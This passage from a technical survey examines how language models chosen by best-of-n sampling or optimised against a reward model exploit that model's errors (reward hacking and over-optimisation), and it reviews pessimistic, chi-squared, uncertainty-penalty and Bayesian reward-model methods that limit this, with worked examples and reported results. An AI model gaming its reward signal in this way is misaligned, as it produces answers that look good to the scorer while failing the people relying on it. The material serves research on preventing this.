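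Their formula gives a default size for the penalty, but designers still have to estimate the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in that estimate at about 71% with five ensemble members. The variance must also reflect how wrong the reward model may be, and ordinary reward models are often poorly calibrated because their training labels don't distinguish slight preferences from overwhelming ones.

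### Pessimism at the time of use

A system can also be cautious when it chooses an answer, without changes to its training or reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how well such a method can do with only one imperfect reward model.

They measure the reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the base model. Let $\hat r$ be the estimated reward, $r^*$ the true one, $\pi_0$ the base policy and $\pi$ the policy that results from choosing among its answers. The average error under the new policy is then limited by

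$$E_\pi\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_\pi = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The quantity $C_\pi$ is the average factor by which the new policy has raised the probability of the answers it gives. Best-of-n can raise a probability by a factor of up to $n$, so its error can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Sampling more answers improves the chance of finding a good one but also raises this limit, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at this rate.

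For example, suppose half of the base model's answers are worthless and almost all the rest are good, and the reward model correctly scores these 0 and 0.8. The remaining one answer in 10,000 is also worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-n selects an answer with this erroneous score whenever one appears, which happens 1% of the time with 100 answers and 63% of the time with 10,000.

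Huang and colleagues instead draw an answer at random, with probabilities

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The program sets the cut-off $c$ so that the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is. Answers that score below the cut-off get probability zero. Above it, an answer's probability rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The formula exactly solves a problem with a *chi-squared* penalty, which depends on the square of the change in each answer's probability.

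The table gives the chance of choosing the flawed answer in the example when the two penalties have the same coefficient $\beta$.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 0.12% |

The KL and chi-squared versions both work well with a strong penalty. As the penalty weakens, the KL version soon gives the flawed answer most of the time, while the chi-squared version hardly changes.

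The guarantee compares the method with any other policy $\pi^*$, such as one that always gives a correct answer. Up to a constant factor, the average true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

$$\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \beta\, C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

If the base model gives a correct answer 5% of the time, $C_{\pi^*}$ is 20. The best $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$, which makes all three terms equal. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee, even with the ideal number of answers. Reducing the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$ tenfold would improve the pessimistic method's guarantee tenfold, but best-of-n's only 4.6-fold.

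The designers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C_{\pi^*}$, so they have to guess $\beta$, much as they had to guess $k$ for a quantilizer. A bad guess reduces performance. But for any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee doesn't get worse as the system samples more answers, so designers can use more computing power without raising the risk beyond the guaranteed limit.

### Tests with answer keys

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is right. This avoids the concern about the gold model, though a developer who had an answer key could train on it directly. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, one of their base models, for the weakest and largest reward models when best-of-n chooses among 8,192 answers.

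| Questions | Reward model | Pessimistic method | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.4 billion | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | 1.4 billion | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | +21.1 | +16.2 |
| MATH (advanced maths) | 1.4 billion | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| MATH | 7 billion | +26.7 | +21.7 |

The pessimistic method clearly helped on school maths with the weak reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ in each case but fixed $n$ for best-of-n, possibly at far too high a value. They suspect that the gap was small because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

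Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n on other grounds. They measure success by *win rate*, which is how often one system's answers beat another's, and prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure under mild conditions. It can still exploit the reward model if $n$ is too large, and they offer a variant that provably does not. Win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is, so a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly disappointing one, and the measure leaves out the losses that a conservative rule is supposed to prevent.

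The chi-squared penalty discourages every unusual answer, including those the reward model judges correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative in practice and penalise each answer according to how unfamiliar it is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts well on similar answers and badly on strange ones, so they use its squared error as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the score. Some learning agents instead receive this kind of error as a bonus, which encourages them to explore unfamiliar situations.

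Yu and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the small network only on school maths. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
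| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from choosing among many answers, even on questions unlike those used to train it. In the last row, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was right less than 2% of the time, compared with 22% for the most familiar-looking answer.

In two of the three rows, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and the reward model together. Using the penalty alone means ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical answer. Its success suggests that the reward model's scores made the choice of answers worse on these questions. The method may also work because a language model's typical answers are right more often than its unusual ones, in which case choosing typical answers would raise accuracy whether or not the penalty measures uncertainty about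 the reward. On tasks where the best answers are unusual, favouring typical answers would hurt performance.

The choice of features also mattered, because an uncertainty estimate that ignores the reward model's features is a weaker guide to that model's errors. In another test on school maths, with most of the weight on the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's features. It was 74.9% when the small network predicted a random network's features, as the methods for exploring agents do.

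### Bayesian reward models in practice

Several groups have tried to improve on ensembles by using a single reward model that represents its own uncertainty. A *Bayesian reward model* learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), developers can use the spread of this distribution as a penalty while they train the language model. A Bayesian reward model may well therefore be part of a conservative method, in which developers represent their uncertainty as Armstrong recommends and act on it as Cohen and Hutter do.

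In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), the model learns a distribution of rewards for each answer, and training penalises answers whose distribution is wide. Its developers report significantly less exploitation of the reward model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward. The method uses the median as its estimate and the width of an interval as its uncertainty. The intervals are guaranteed to contain the right value at a stated rate, but such guarantees normally assume that new answers resemble those used for calibration, and optimising a language model tends to break that assumption.

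*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to writing the reason for caution into the prior. Its model builds each reward from hidden factors that cannot be negative, and the prior favours using few of them. This design is meant to keep the model from relying on misleading features such as length and style. The researchers report substantially less over-optimisation than with strong alternatives, and better results on unfamiliar data. As Armstrong would expect, a better model can address a known bias directly, without a general rule against high scores.

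A conservative rule can also be part of the reward function. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model in the usual way, then trains it further to give pessimistic scores. It aims to produce a reward that a system could maximise without a KL penalty or any other limit. If this worked reliably, the system would be an ordinary maximiser with all the caution in its objective.

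These methods change both the reward model and the decision rule, so an improvement over an ordinary reward model could come from either change or both. A direct test would keep one posterior fixed and compare its mean with its penalised mean, as Coste and colleagues did with ensembles.

Smith and Winkler's correction has a newer application in systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best on a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the selected change's measured gain on a fresh test set is too high, on average, by exactly the amount that shrinkage would remove.

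The error can be larger when the system accepts only changes that appear to help. Suppose a proposal makes the system worse by one point, and the test has a standard error of one point. The proposal has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, its measured gain averages about half a point, even though it actually causes a one-point loss. If most proposals are harmful, many accepted ones will be mistakes of this kind, and the system will make fewer of them if it compares a corrected gain with zero.

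### Human judges and rare disasters

Coste, Eisenstein, Huang, Yu and their colleagues scored the final answers with other models or with answer keys, so their comparisons don't establish which rule people would prefer. The systems were also small. Huang and colleagues used language models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues mainly tested an old reward model with easily exposed weaknesses. Caution helped most with weak reward models, so its benefit might shrink as reward models improve, or return once stronger systems search harder.

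A more basic difficulty is that all these tests measure average quality. Suppose an averaging system scores 0.80 on ordinary questions but causes a disaster worth −1,000 on one question in 10,000. A cautious system scores 0.78 and never causes a disaster, so it is better on average, by 0.78 to 0.70. But a test with 1,000 questions, the number Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n, has a 90% chance of containing no disasters, and the averaging system would then appear better.

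Even a much longer test with an answer key would not show the difference, because every wrong answer scores zero, whether it is an arithmetic slip or dangerous advice. A test of caution against disaster needs failures that score far lower than ordinary mistakes and happen often enough to affect the results. Bengio and colleagues' game with the exploding rewards had both features, but its agent began with the correct prior, which favoured averaging.
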